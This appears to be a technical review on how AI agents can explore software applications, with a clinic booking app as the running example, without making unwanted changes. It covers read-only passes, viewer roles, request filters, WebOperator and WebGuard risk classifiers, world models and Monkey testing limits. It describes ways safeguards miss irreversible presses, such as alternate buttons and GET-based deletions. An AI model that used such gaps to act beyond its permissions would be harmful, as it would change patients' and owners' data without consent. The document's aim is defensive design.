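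The tree may also omit what is inside a web view, a small browser window embedded in an application, so a clinic application that just wraps a website could look almost empty. The tree also lists elements that can't be seen. In Rico, 48.7% of elements had no visible area. It can also be wrong about what responds to a tap. In 18.42% of the AndroidControl clicks that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could match to an element, the tree marked neither that element nor anything enclosing it as clickable. Some of those clicks may have done nothing, but an agent that takes its list of controls only from the tree would probably miss a few real ones, so it needs the screenshot as well.

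### Guessing the function from the picture

If an icon has no name, the model has to infer its function from its appearance and surroundings. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests this with 2,753 questions about screenshots from six operating systems. Some questions ask the model to find the part of the screen with a particular function, such as switching workspaces. Others highlight an element and ask what would happen if the user interacted with it. The wrong answer choices include the functions of similar-looking elements on the same screen.

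The table gives results for finding regions of the screen, which are groups of related controls such as a toolbar.

| Model | Found from a description of the region | Found from its function |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 93.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.3% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 31.4% |

The low scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 probably reflect poor pointing more than poor understanding, since both models did almost as badly when the question described the region. The commercial models did better than the open ones on the questions about what would happen. All of these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

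For exploration, the kind of mistake the models made matters more than their scores. The look-alikes consistently fooled them, so their wrong guesses tend to be plausible. Suppose the clinic's application has two paper-plane icons, one that submits a form and one that texts the patient. A model that confuses them will write a confident, sensible note about the wrong icon. *AutoGUI-v2* also found that all models struggled with uncommon actions.

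Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answer key from screenshots, describing what each region does, and people then checked the descriptions. The answers therefore reflect what a careful reader of the screen would expect, which may differ from what the application does. Gemini was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score.

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) tested models with multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 292 applications. The models generally knew what individual controls do but lacked the knowledge to track the system's state. This fits the limits of the read-only pass, in which a model may well recognise an archive icon but not know which appointment it would archive.

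### When looking changes something

Some of the steps above can have side effects. Opening a message can mark it as read and send the patient a read receipt. Setting the message back to unread restores the receptionist's list but doesn't withdraw the receipt. The agent can often learn enough from the first line shown in the inbox. Opening a list of notifications can also clear the count of new ones, so the agent should take a screenshot of the count first.

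Hovering can start a video preview or load the page behind a link. The site may count the page load as a visit, and some social networks show people who has visited their profile.

On a touch screen, a long press often takes the place of hovering. It may show an icon's name, but it may also select an item, open an editing menu or pick up an appointment for dragging to another time. If the agent's press drifts slightly before release, a 10:00 appointment could move to 10:30. The accessibility tree marks which elements respond to a long press, but not what they do in response. The agent should therefore try long presses only on made-up records and check the record afterwards.

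Wang and colleagues' 2026 position paper nevertheless recommends hovering and scrolling as "low-cost survey actions" before an agent commits to anything. Their framework, "Agent Cybernetics", applies cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication, to AI agents. The advice comes from the black-box principle, which holds that people can learn to control a system without seeing inside it by trying different inputs and watching the outputs. They want agents to treat everything they already believe about an application, including beliefs based on its documentation, as a hypothesis to check.

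The paper calls its recommendations falsifiable but reports no experiments on any of them, including this one. One could fairly easily design a test that runs the same agent on the same applications with and without the survey actions and counts the unwanted changes.

The black-box principle also requires inputs to which different systems respond differently, and this counts against the advice. Two booking systems may look identical even though only one texts patients when an appointment moves. Both will respond to hovering and scrolling in the same way, so the agent would learn nothing about the difference. Survey actions are still a sensible way to find out where things are, and they carry little risk when the agent avoids the exceptions above.

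### Google Web Accelerator, 2005

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program designed to make pages open faster by loading them before the user clicked their links (prefetching). Within days, people were losing data.

In its blog post *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005), the software company 37signals said that users of Backpack, its new application for organising personal information, had reported that their pages were disappearing. The company found that the accelerator was following every link on the page, including links such as "delete this". It did not trigger the "Are you sure?" prompts because they were scripts that ran when somebody clicked, and the accelerator requested each link's address without clicking.

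According to *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005), a few users also complained of deleted accounts in Backpack and Basecamp, both 37signals applications. The company blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of working out the cause. Marissa Mayer of Google told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because links that perform functions such as deletion typically have one, but she conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletion should technically use a button, not a link.

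It is less clear which links the accelerator loaded. One commenter on the blog tried it on administration pages with delete links and lost nothing. Another could get it to load an ordinary link only by hovering over it for about half a second, and a third also thought it responded to the pointer's movements. But others besides 37signals reported damage. One commenter's company lost important sales leads from its database, and other users were logged out of their email as soon as they signed in, apparently because the accelerator had followed the sign-out link.

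The delete links had caused little trouble until then because they were behind a login, where search engines' crawlers could not reach them. The accelerator ran on the user's own computer and could reach whatever the user could. An exploring agent has the same access. To find out where a link leads, it is safer for the agent to read the address than to copy it into a new tab, which opens the link under the owner's login and skips any prompt attached to the click.

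Another commenter on Signal v. Noise said he had built systems that lock a record for everyone else when one person opens it for editing. In an application like that, an agent that opens thirty appointment forms just to read them could stop the receptionist from changing any of those appointments.

### What the web standard means by "safe"

Browsers and many applications send requests to servers, and each request has a method. GET retrieves a page or other data, POST sends data for the server to process, PUT replaces something and DELETE removes it. *HTTP Semantics* (ed. Fielding, 2022), the current standard, calls a method safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the program sending the request neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, as are the less common HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. The category is meant to let people run crawlers and prefetching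 programs without worrying about causing harm.

The definition of a safe request covers only what the sender asks for, so the server may still do more. Most servers log each request, and a GET request that follows an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account. These requests remain safe under the standard because the sender did not request the extra effect and cannot be held accountable for it. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, also counts requests as safe when the server logs them or keeps statistics.

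The standard also covers the mistake from 2005. It gives the example of an address such as "page?do=delete", where a GET request deletes something, and requires the site's owner to disable that action for safe methods. The accelerator's question-mark rule would have skipped this address, but not one such as "/page/17/delete".

The standard in force in 2005 was easier to read as optional. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that its wording was only that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve data. A companion document defines that phrase as allowing valid exceptions. Developers at the time argued about whether logging in was such an exception.

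Responsibility in this sense is separate from whether an action has side effects. If a badly built application deletes a patient's record when the agent opens a link, the provider is at fault, but the clinic has still lost the record.

### Making the application refuse changes

The developer can make changes impossible, or at least much harder, instead of relying on the agent to avoid them. The simplest way is to give the agent an account with a viewer role, which can see the clinic's data but not edit it. The provider's server checks the account's permissions on every request, so this protection holds even when the agent presses the wrong icon.

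Before relying on the viewer role, the tester should log in as the viewer, try to move a made-up appointment, and check from the owner's account that it hasn't moved. A viewer can often still mark messages as read, change their own notification settings or export data.

A limited account may not show every control, so the developer can capture the same screens as a viewer and as the owner of a disposable account, then compare them. The controls that appear only for the owner are a rough list of the ones that change something. The list will include some harmless controls, such as the clinic's billing history, and will miss those that the application shows to everyone but blocks when a viewer presses them.

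Small applications often have no viewer role. The developer can then put a filter between the device and the internet that passes only requests meant to retrieve data. It would work as follows:

1. The tester logs in with the filter off, because logging in normally takes a POST request.
2. The tester saves a snapshot of the device.
3. The filter starts to pass GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests and to block POST, PUT, PATCH (which edits part of a record) and DELETE.
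4. The agent explores. If it presses "Save" on an appointment, the filter blocks the request and records its address.
5. The tester restores the snapshot before turning the filter off.

The last step matters because some applications store a failed change on the device and send it again later. Without the restore, the clinic's reminder could go out an hour after the exploration ended.

A filter like this will sometimes block harmless searches, because many applications use POST for search terms that can be too long or too private for an address. The clinic's patient search might then fail, and the agent could wrongly note that the search box doesn't work. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (IETF, 2025) describes a newer method, QUERY, which carries search terms in the body of the request, as POST does, but counts as safe. A filter should allow QUERY, although one built from the 2022 list would block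 it. For applications that still search with POST, the developer can allow individual addresses after checking what they do.

Blocking rarer HTTP methods such as OPTIONS or PATCH can also interfere with the rendering of pages that rely on JavaScript, according to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*. The agent may then see a calendar with its events missing and report that it is empty.

The filter can also block too little. It would have let the delete links of 2005 through, since those were GET requests. It can miss changes sent over a WebSocket, a connection that typically opens with a GET request and then carries messages in both directions without methods. The developer should block these connections too, although the application will then lose live updates. On a phone or tablet, the filter has to decrypt the application's traffic to see the methods, which some applications prevent.

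Where the application offers a viewer role, it is better than a filter because the provider knows which requests change data, while the filter has to infer this from the request's method. Using both helps because the filter blocks some changes the role permits, such as changes to the viewer's own settings. Neither stops the agent from changing the tablet itself, so the tablet still needs a snapshot.

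## Predicting which controls are safe to press

After a read-only pass, the agent can still only guess what some controls do, so before pressing one it can estimate whether the press would change anything. Researchers have tried hand-written rules, models trained to grade the risk of an action, and models that predict the next screen. All of these make mistakes, and even if a method misses only a small share of dangerous controls, the agent will probably press some of them during a long exploration.

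### Tree search: try it, then reset

The problem came up early in work on tree search, in which an agent tries several actions from the same page, scores the resulting pages, and continues from the most promising one. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) let an agent try up to five actions from each page and examine up to 20 pages per search. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of privately hosted websites.

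Koh and colleagues' search program returns to an earlier page by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led there. They chose this over the browser's Back button because Back can lose the scroll position and any typed text. But a clinic can't reset its real application this way, so a reminder that the agent sent during the search would still reach the patient.

Koh and colleagues write that real use would require excluding destructive actions, which change a site irreversibly, such as placing an order. They suggest a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive, hand-written rules for pages known to be off limits, or a model that simulates an action's result. They also point out that the danger is harder to avoid if the agent makes several complete attempts and keeps the best one, because it has to finish each attempt before it can be scored. For example, an agent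 that makes five attempts at charging a deposit could charge it five times.

### WebOperator's rules

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, describe a tree search that allows for permanent changes. They call an action destructive if it changes what the server or the browser stores. This is much broader than "irreversible", and covers moving an appointment as well as deleting a patient. Their December 2025 design works like this:

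1. GPT-4o proposes up to three actions for the current page. The program rejects those that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
2. The model estimates how much each action would help with the task, without performing it.
3. A few rules mark each action as destructive or safe.
4. The program usually performs the safe actions first and postpones the destructive ones.
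5. After each action, the program checks which requests the browser sent. It treats GET as harmless, and POST, PUT, DELETE or PATCH as a strong sign that something changed.
6. After a destructive action, the program discards all earlier pages from its search and starts again from the current page.

In step 6, the agent accepts the change instead of trying to reverse it. If it has moved the 10:00 appointment to 11:00, for example, a stored path that starts by opening the 10:00 appointment no longer works, and repeating it could open someone else's appointment.

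Under the rules in step 3, no action counts as destructive if the user isn't logged in. When the user is logged in, a click counts as destructive only if it lands on an enabled button that doesn't open a pop-up and whose label doesn't suggest navigation or a temporary effect, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". Typing followed by Enter also counts as destructive, because Enter often submits a form. All other actions count as safe.

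These rules would flag the clinic's "Charge deposit" button, but they would let some real changes through:

- **Links.** The "delete this" links that Google's accelerator followed in 2005 were links, so the rules would call them safe. They also worked through GET requests, so the network check would miss them too.
- **Actions without a login.** If patients can book on the clinic's public page without an account, a logged-out agent could take a real slot, and no rule would flag it beforehand.
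- **Menus that save by themselves.** If choosing a new room from a drop-down list saves it at once, the rules would call the choice safe. The network check would probably notice the change afterwards.

The network check also comes too late for the six permanent controls. For example, it can detect a text message only after the message has been sent.

Step 1 can itself cause side effects. When the model proposes going to a web address, the program may first open it in a new tab, under the user's login, to check whether it is valid. Dihan and colleagues say that this leaves the main environment unchanged, but opening an address like those behind the delete links of 2005 would trigger the deletion before the rules had assessed the action.

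Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may fail on unusual controls and lead to irreversible changes. They call their backtracking method a reliable backup for such cases. It repeats the stored steps in a separate tab and stops if the page no longer matches the stored copy. This keeps the agent from working from an outdated page, but it doesn't restore data that has been changed.

### What the tests of WebOperator measured

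WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps. Koh and colleagues' search had completed 19.2% with the same model, and the best earlier tree search had completed 37.2%. WebOperator was only slightly ahead of agents without tree search, one of which had reached 53.0%.

Dihan and colleagues also tested the system on 155 of the tasks, adding its parts one at a time. The table shows the last few stages, with task counts calculated from the published percentages.

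| Version | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Several proposed actions, no tree search | 54.84% | 85 |
| With ordinary tree search | 51.61% | 80 |
| With handling of destructive actions, and saved pages to return to | 51.61% | 80 |
| With the rule that postpones destructive actions and premature endings | 58.71% | 91 |
| With trial runs in a separate tab before going back | 60.00% | 93 |

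Noticing destructive actions did not raise the overall success rate, but postponing them seems to have helped. An agent that tries the safe options first may finish without needing the destructive ones. This would also reduce side effects, but the benchmark measures only task completion, not the unwanted changes the agent made along the way.

The network check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the rules had flagged as destructive, so roughly five in eight warnings were false alarms. This figure does not show how many destructive actions the rules missed, which matters more for a real account. The network check also makes errors, because it classifies a search sent by POST as destructive and a deletion sent by GET as harmless.

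### Classifiers trained on labelled actions

A classifier learns from examples which actions are risky, so nobody has to write rules for every kind of button. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites and gave each one of three labels:

- **SAFE:** no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- **LOW:** minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a cart.
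- **HIGH:** significant or irreversible effects, possibly on other people, such as sending an email or deleting an account.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour looking for state-changing actions on each site. To avoid harm, they performed an action only if they could not judge its risk otherwise, so many labels record what the annotators expected to happen. On the pages they annotated, everything they did not mark as state-changing was labeled SAFE by default, so a dangerous control they overlooked could have entered the data as SAFE. Three reviewers then checked the labels.

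The most important measure is recall, the share of HIGH actions that a model labels HIGH. Zheng and colleagues tested general models given only instructions, and small Qwen models that they trained on 1,982 of the actions. Most models received either the page's structure as text or a screenshot, and the table shows the better result.

| Model | Low-traffic sites | New subject areas | New sites in familiar areas | Familiar sites |
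|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.3% | 54.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.0% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 47.1% |
| o3 | 31.2% | 38.7% | 50.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, untrained | 30.0% | 29.6% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| The same model after training | 88.0% | 68.8% | 90.2% | 84.0% |

"Untrained" and "after training" refer only to training on these labels. The general models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better. Training on fewer than 2,000 examples helps a lot, but it helps less in new subject areas. When the researchers kept all social and entertainment sites out of the training data, the trained model missed nearly a third of the HIGH actions on those sites. The 88.0% on low-traffic sites, which are the closest match to the clinic's application, appears to be based on only about 50 HIGH actions. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from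 76% to 94%.

Models with extended reasoning were more accurate overall than similar models without it, but they recognised fewer HIGH actions. Choosing a filter by overall accuracy could therefore let more dangerous presses through. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem. On low-traffic sites, it caught 64.0% of HIGH actions from screenshots but correctly labelled only 8.6% of LOW ones.

A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a stricter threshold. Zheng and colleagues let the user decide whether the agent should pause at LOW or only at HIGH. A HIGH action that the model labels LOW counts as a miss in the table, but pausing at LOW would still stop it. When an agent explores an account with real data, it makes sense to let it press only the controls that the classifier labels SAFE.

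In 2024, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, whose grades of reversibility appeared earlier, tested five language models on 1,439 recorded phone actions. The models predicted whether people would let an agent perform each action without asking, would want to confirm it, or would insist on doing it themselves. Explaining the researchers' classification to them improved their predictions, but the models still could not reliably sort actions into its subtler categories.

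The phone models tended to overestimate the impact of actions, whereas Zheng and colleagues' general models often labelled dangerous actions as SAFE or LOW. The mix of examples may explain some of this difference. About 85% of the phone recordings came from two older collections, AndroidControl and MoTIF, in which annotators rated only 7.80% and 1.86% of the actions as having at least moderate impact. Actions with little or no impact are hard to underestimate. In *WebGuard*, by contrast, about two-thirds of the actions were LOW or HIGH.

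Some other models check whether an agent's next action is correct for the user's task, rather than whether it can be undone. *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic of this kind. A correct action, such as charging a deposit, can still be permanent, and when an agent explores without a task, the critic has nothing to compare the action with.

### Predicting the next screen

A model that predicts the result of an action is often called a world model. For a "Delete" button, it might describe the patient list with one name missing, rather than label the button as risky. The agent, or another model, then decides whether that result is acceptable.

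*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) uses a language model in this way to plan tasks on websites. Its system, WebDreamer, predicts the results of several actions before performing one. It is four to five times more efficient than tree search, with competitive results. The researchers also trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million synthesised web interactions. It performed about as well as GPT-4o, and surpassed it after further training on a particular kind of website. This further training is difficult for an unfamiliar application because it needs examples of how the application behaves, which the developer may not have until somebody has explored it.

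*How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of predicting the next screen of a phone application. A model can describe only the change, describe the whole screen, write code that draws the screen, or generate a picture of it. Another model gave the text predictions up to five points each for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Xu and colleagues' best model scored 12.74 out of 15 when it described only the change, and 8.37 when it described the whole screen.

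They then tested whether predictions help agents with AndroidWorld tasks. The agent proposed three actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and Gemini 3 Flash chose among them. The table shows the success rates for a simple set-up, in which the agent chooses an action with little further checking, and a stronger one, which adds more reasoning and reflection.

| Agent | No prediction | Change in words | Whole screen in words | Screen drawn from code |
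|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, simple set-up | 50.57% | 66.59% | 67.89% | 53.44% |
| GPT-5.4, simple set-up | 56.03% | 63.79% | 60.34% | 58.62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, simple set-up | 40.08% | 44.61% | 39.01% | 40.95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stronger set-up | 57.18% | 55.17% | 51.94% | 51.07% |

Predictions helped the larger models, but every type made the stronger Qwen agent worse. Xu and colleagues explain that the world model can predict the wrong next screen even when the agent has proposed the right action, especially if the result depends on an application's own business logic. This is a serious weakness for exploration, because the agent is trying to learn that logic. In the clinic, a world model would have to guess whether moving an appointment texts the patient. Predictions also made GPT-5.4's runs about 4.6 times as long, even in the format that lengthened them least.

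Even a correct prediction of the next screen leaves out effects that don't appear there. The model trained by Xu and colleagues also probably saw few examples of sending, paying or deleting, because one of its training sources was AndroidControl, where few actions have serious consequences. This may make its predictions for those actions less reliable. The success rates Xu and colleagues report do not separate risky actions from harmless ones.

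The experiments suggest that an agent should see the predictions before it chooses an action. Phone agents were often so confident that their three proposed actions were nearly the same, which left the world model little to compare. Xu and colleagues also tried predicting what would happen if the agent pressed each control on the screen, about 35 per screenshot. An exploring agent could use these predictions to decide which controls to leave until it has a safer place to try them.

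### How a miss rate becomes a risk

A tenth of the clinic's controls are irreversible, so 40 random presses carry a risk of about 98.5% (1 − 0.9^40), as in the first example. Now add a filter that blocks a share *r* of the irreversible presses, and count each blocked press as one of the agent's steps. Over *n* steps, the chance becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − *r*))^*n*

The table applies this formula to runs of 40 and 1,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues estimated that exploring an application thoroughly takes at least 1,000 steps. The 68.8% row uses the trained classifier's recall in new subject areas, although HIGH is not quite the same as irreversible.

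| Irreversible presses blocked | Risk in 40 steps | Risk in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 68.8% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 4% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk below 1% in the short run, the filter would have to block about 99.75% of irreversible presses. None of the classifiers above comes close. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall intolerable for payments and legal commitments, because it misses one risky action in 20.

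Real exploration differs from this calculation in several ways, and not all of them make it safer:

- **Agents don't press at random.** A model that reads "Delete patient" may well avoid it without a filter. But a practice task about reminders leads the agent straight to the button that sends one.
- **Many explorers try each control once.** An agent that presses all 60 controls once is certain to reach the six irreversible ones. With a filter that independently misses each of them 10% of the time, the risk is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, which is higher than for 40 random presses.
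- **Mistakes repeat.** The formula gives the filter a fresh chance to catch the button on every press. In practice, a filter that mistakes the reminder icon for "submit" will probably do so every time, and the patient could get several texts.
- **Some actions need two presses.** If "Delete" opens a confirmation window, the filter has a second chance to stop the deletion. This helps less than it seems to if the same model misreads both screens.
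- **The share of dangerous controls varies.** A tenth is an invented figure. A messaging application may have a send button on nearly every screen, while a weather application may have none.

The filter's measured recall may also not apply to this application. The clinic's developer could run the filter on the 18 state-changing controls in a disposable account and check which ones it flags. If it misses any of the six irreversible controls, the developer can add them to a fixed list of controls the agent must not press.

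### False alarms

A filter that blocks too much leaves gaps in the agent's notes. Suppose it catches 90% of the clinic's six irreversible controls and wrongly blocks 10% of the other 54. It would block 5.4 controls from each group on average, so half of the controls it blocks would be harmless. The error rate among blocked controls is this high because harmless controls outnumber irreversible ones nine to one.

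The label "Remove filter" shows how such mistakes arise. In the clinic, the button might simply clear a search so that the calendar shows every practitioner again. A model that reacts to the word "remove" could classify it as risky, and WebOperator's rules would flag it because it is a button with no exempted word. But a button with the same label could delete one of the receptionist's saved filters. The agent can often tell which from the button's position. Next to a search term above the calendar, it probably clears the view, while on a settings page it probably deletes the saved filter.

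Zheng and colleagues found similar errors. Their models labelled a "Checkout" button as HIGH, although clicking it does not necessarily place an order, and labelled steps in the middle of a passport application as HIGH, when the real risk came with the final "Submit". The second error does less harm to exploration, since some applications save a form before anyone submits it.

Even if WebOperator's rules allow a patient search sent by POST, its network check would classify the search as a change, and the program would discard all its earlier pages. After every search, the agent would be unable to go back to those pages, even though nothing in the clinic's account had changed.

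False alarms are easier to handle in exploration than in deployment, because nobody is waiting for a result. The agent can skip each blocked control, save a screenshot of it and carry on. In the example above, the receptionist would have about 11 controls to review afterwards, and she would probably see at a glance that "Remove filter" is harmless. The agent can then try the harmless controls in a later session and learn the others from the manual or a demonstration.

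## Setting limits on the run: practices from automated app testing

Even a good filter lets some dangerous presses through, so the developer also needs limits that apply whatever the agent presses. Software testers have long dealt with this problem because they leave programs to click through applications unattended, mainly to find crashes. Their tools can restrict where such a program goes, how fast it works and when it stops.

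### Tools that explore without a person

Monkey, a program that comes with Android, sends random taps, swipes and key presses to a phone or emulator. DroidBot, a research tool from 2017, reads the view hierarchy and builds a map of the screens it has seen. By default it explores depth-first, as *OSExpert* does. Google's Robo test, part of Firebase Test Lab, also crawls an application screen by screen, and Crawljax clicks through websites in a browser.

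These tools already supply data for AI agents. Sun and colleagues, for example, used a tool based on DroidBot to explore most of the applications in their video collection. They hired people to explore the rest because automated tools are poor at imitating real users.

### The limits built into Monkey

With no options set, Monkey sends input to every application on the device, according to Android Developers. Someone testing the clinic's application could restrict it with a command like this:

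`adb shell monkey -p com.example.clinic --pct-syskeys 0 --throttle 2000 -s 42 500`

| Part of the command | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `-p com.example.clinic` | Blocks moves to other applications | A swipe from the edge of the screen may open the system's quick settings |
| `--pct-syskeys 0` | Leaves out system keys such as Home, Start Call and Volume | Other categories of random input can still press Back or Menu |
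| `--throttle 2000` | Waits two seconds between inputs | A slow save may take longer than that |
| `-s 42` | Sets a seed, so the next run sends the same inputs | The same tap may land on a different control |
| `500` | Stops after 500 inputs | The device stays in whatever state the last input left it |

To copy the testing rule of staying within one application, an agent's developer can have the program check which application is on screen before each action. The rule reduces coverage somewhat. LLM-Explorer, the system by Zhao and colleagues, automatically returns when it leaves the application it is exploring. In a contacts application, it missed the page for adding a number to an existing contact because the path there went through a dial pad in another application.

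Android Developers tells testers to add the second application to the allowed list in such cases. The clinic's developer should do this only after checking what the second application contains. If the booking application opens the tablet's contact list, for example, the emulator's list should hold only invented contacts.

**Speed.** Monkey sends inputs as fast as it can unless the tester sets a delay. Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 seconds per step for Monkey, 5.19 for LLM-Explorer and 19.10 for DroidAgent, an explorer that consults a language model at nearly every step. If a tester takes a minute to notice a problem and stop the run, Monkey will take about 76 more steps in that time, LLM-Explorer about 12 and DroidAgent about three. A delay also gives the application time to finish saving before the next input.

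**Repeatability.** Reusing a seed repeats the inputs, but the results can differ. If the first run moved the 10:00 appointment, the same tap in the second run may open another patient's appointment. The run is repeatable only if both the device and the account start in the same state. A seed also doesn't control what a language model chooses, so an agent's developer should save the full trajectory to be able to see which press caused a change, even if nobody can reproduce the run.

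**Exclusions.** *Monkey Commands*, a blog copy of Monkey's usage text, lists options for loading a file of allowed or forbidden applications. Neither that text nor the official manual lists an option for excluding a single button. Robo and Crawljax are more useful here because testers can name elements for the crawler to skip. Robo also accepts a test account's login details, so it doesn't have to make up a password.

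A list of forbidden buttons works only if it covers every route to an action. Suppose the clinic's list includes the "Text reminder" button on the appointment page, but a bell icon on the patient page sends the same text. The agent can still send the text by clicking the bell. The developer can prevent this by also using the network filter described earlier to block the address that both buttons send their requests to.

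### Telling the application that a test is running

Android lets an application check whether a test program is operating it. Android Developers' *ActivityManager* describes the function isUserAMonkey, which returns true if the interface is "currently being messed with by a monkey". A developer can have the application call this function before it does anything that should not happen in a test. Android Developers' *UiAutomation* gives "calling 911 or posting on public forums" as examples of such actions.

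Agents other than Monkey can also turn on this signal if they are built on UiAutomation, Android's toolkit for simulating a user's input. The signal is off by default, so an agent's developer has to remember to turn it on.

The signal also does nothing unless the application checks for it. According to a comment in Android's source code, Google's *Allow for declaring a test as a monkey type test*, "some applications" read the signal and "may choose" not to submit anything. The clinic's provider would have had to build that check into the reminder button. The developer can find out whether it did by turning the signal on in the test clinic, pressing the button and seeing whether the tester's phone receives a text.

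If the provider did write such a check, the agent might record that the reminder button does nothing, when it works for the receptionist. Some applications also use the signal to make testing easier. *Is your user a goat?* (2015), a blog post about Android oddities, suggests using it to skip screens that Monkey could not get past, such as one that asks for authorization. An agent exploring an application that does this would never learn that the screen exists. The developer should therefore try a few important controls again with the signal off, still in the test clinic.

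A newer function, isRunningInUserTestHarness, is easy to confuse with this one. It is meant for skipping set-up screens on banks of test devices and, according to Android Developers, does not return true on an ordinary device running a test.

### How much the explorers find

Earlier studies found that Monkey's random input often beat more sophisticated tools. Zhao and colleagues got a different result in 2025 after giving six explorers two hours in each of 20 Android applications, including contacts, email and text messaging. They measured the share of each application's activities (roughly, its separate functions) that each explorer reached.

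| Explorer | How it chooses actions | Activities reached | Steps in two hours | Language model cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | At random | 31.22% | About 9,100 | None |
| GPTDroid | A language model picks each action | 28.62% | About 1,300 | $1.07 |
| DroidBot | Depth-first, using a map | 48.68% | About 2,400 | None |
| Humanoid | A neural network imitates human users | 52.28% | About 2,300 | None |
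| DroidAgent | Language models plan tasks and pick actions | 60.13% | About 380 | $16.31 |
| LLM-Explorer | At random among untried actions, using a map | 64.58% | About 1,400 | $0.11 |
| People | | 66.74% | | |

The step counts are estimated from the average time per step. Zhao and colleagues say elsewhere that Monkey took over 20,000 steps, so its figure here may be far too low. GPTDroid's score comes from a reimplementation, because its original code was not fully usable. The human figure combines at least two sessions per application, each at least ten minutes long, by experienced smartphone users. The language models date from 2023, so newer ones might change the ranking.

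LLM-Explorer costs little because it does not ask the language model what to press. It works as follows:

1. When it reaches a new kind of screen, GPT-3.5 groups the controls that seem to do the same thing, such as the number keys on a calculator.
2. The program picks an untried group at random from the current screen. If there is none, it picks one from any screen it has seen.
3. It uses its map to find the shortest route to that control. If the route fails, it tries others, and then restarts the application and tries from the beginning.
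4. If the control is a text field, GPT-3.5 writes something suitable to type.
5. The run ends when no untried groups remain.

Step 1 also prevents some side effects. On a page for importing files, LLM-Explorer treated all the file names as one group and imported a single file to learn how importing works. But the grouping can be wrong. In one application, it grouped "Privacy policy" with "Third-party licenses", pressed only the first and never opened the second page. In the clinic, if a model grouped "Archive note" with "Delete patient record", chance would determine which one the agent pressed.

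Step 4 probably adds side effects. Zhao and colleagues show LLM-Explorer creating a contact called John Doe, with a phone number, a postal address and a matching email address. They count this as a strength, because sensible text passes an application's input checks, while random text would often fail them and not be saved. An explorer that fills in forms well therefore leaves more records behind, and the records look real.

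The table also shows that the cheapest explorer doesn't necessarily take the fewest steps. LLM-Explorer's model fees were 148 times lower than DroidAgent's, but it took nearly four times as many steps to reach 4.45 percentage points more of the activities. If every step carried the same risk, DroidAgent would be the better choice for a real account. But DroidAgent plans whole tasks, so its steps may be more likely to save or send something, though nobody has measured this.

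LLM-Explorer's coverage levelled off after about 1,500 steps. Later steps can still change data, but the agent learns very little from them. A developer can set the program to stop after a fixed number of steps without a new screen.

### Spending presses where they teach something

Han and colleagues limit presses differently, setting a separate limit for each of four kinds of screen region. A model that reads images divides the screen into these regions before the explorer acts on it. The first column below uses Han and colleagues' categories, and the clinic examples are invented.

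| Region | Clinic example | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Tabs for day, week and month | Highest |
| Functional | Search box, "Charge deposit" | The same or lower |
| Repeated content | Appointments in the calendar | Two items |
| Distraction | An advertisement for the paid version | None |

Within a screen, the explorer tries navigation and functional controls before repeated content, and skips controls that duplicate one it has already tried. After each action, it tries to return to the screen it came from. If it lands on a different screen, it adds the unexpected move to its map as a new link, then uses the map to find its way back.

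This explorer found an average of 148 distinct screens and 29 activities after 600 steps in each of 20 popular Chinese applications. LLM-Explorer found 54 screens and seven activities in the same number of steps, and only 101 screens after about 1,500. The new explorer also covered more of the screens needed for tasks in three benchmarks (74.1% compared with 57.2%).

These comparisons call for caution because Zhao and colleagues and Han and colleagues each found their own system best. DroidAgent came a close second in the first comparison but found the fewest screens in the second, where it failed to run on one application. The choice of applications may explain part of this difference, since the first set was mostly small and open-source, while the second included large commercial ones such as Taobao.

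If the advantage holds up, an agent would learn more per press and so need fewer presses, leaving fewer chances for side effects. The limit on repeated content also protects privacy. In a calendar with 200 patient appointments, the agent would open two instead of 200.

However, two items may be too few to show how an application behaves. If both appointments are ordinary, the agent won't see what a cancelled one looks like. A developer who has added test records to the account can specify which ones to open, instead of letting the program choose any two.

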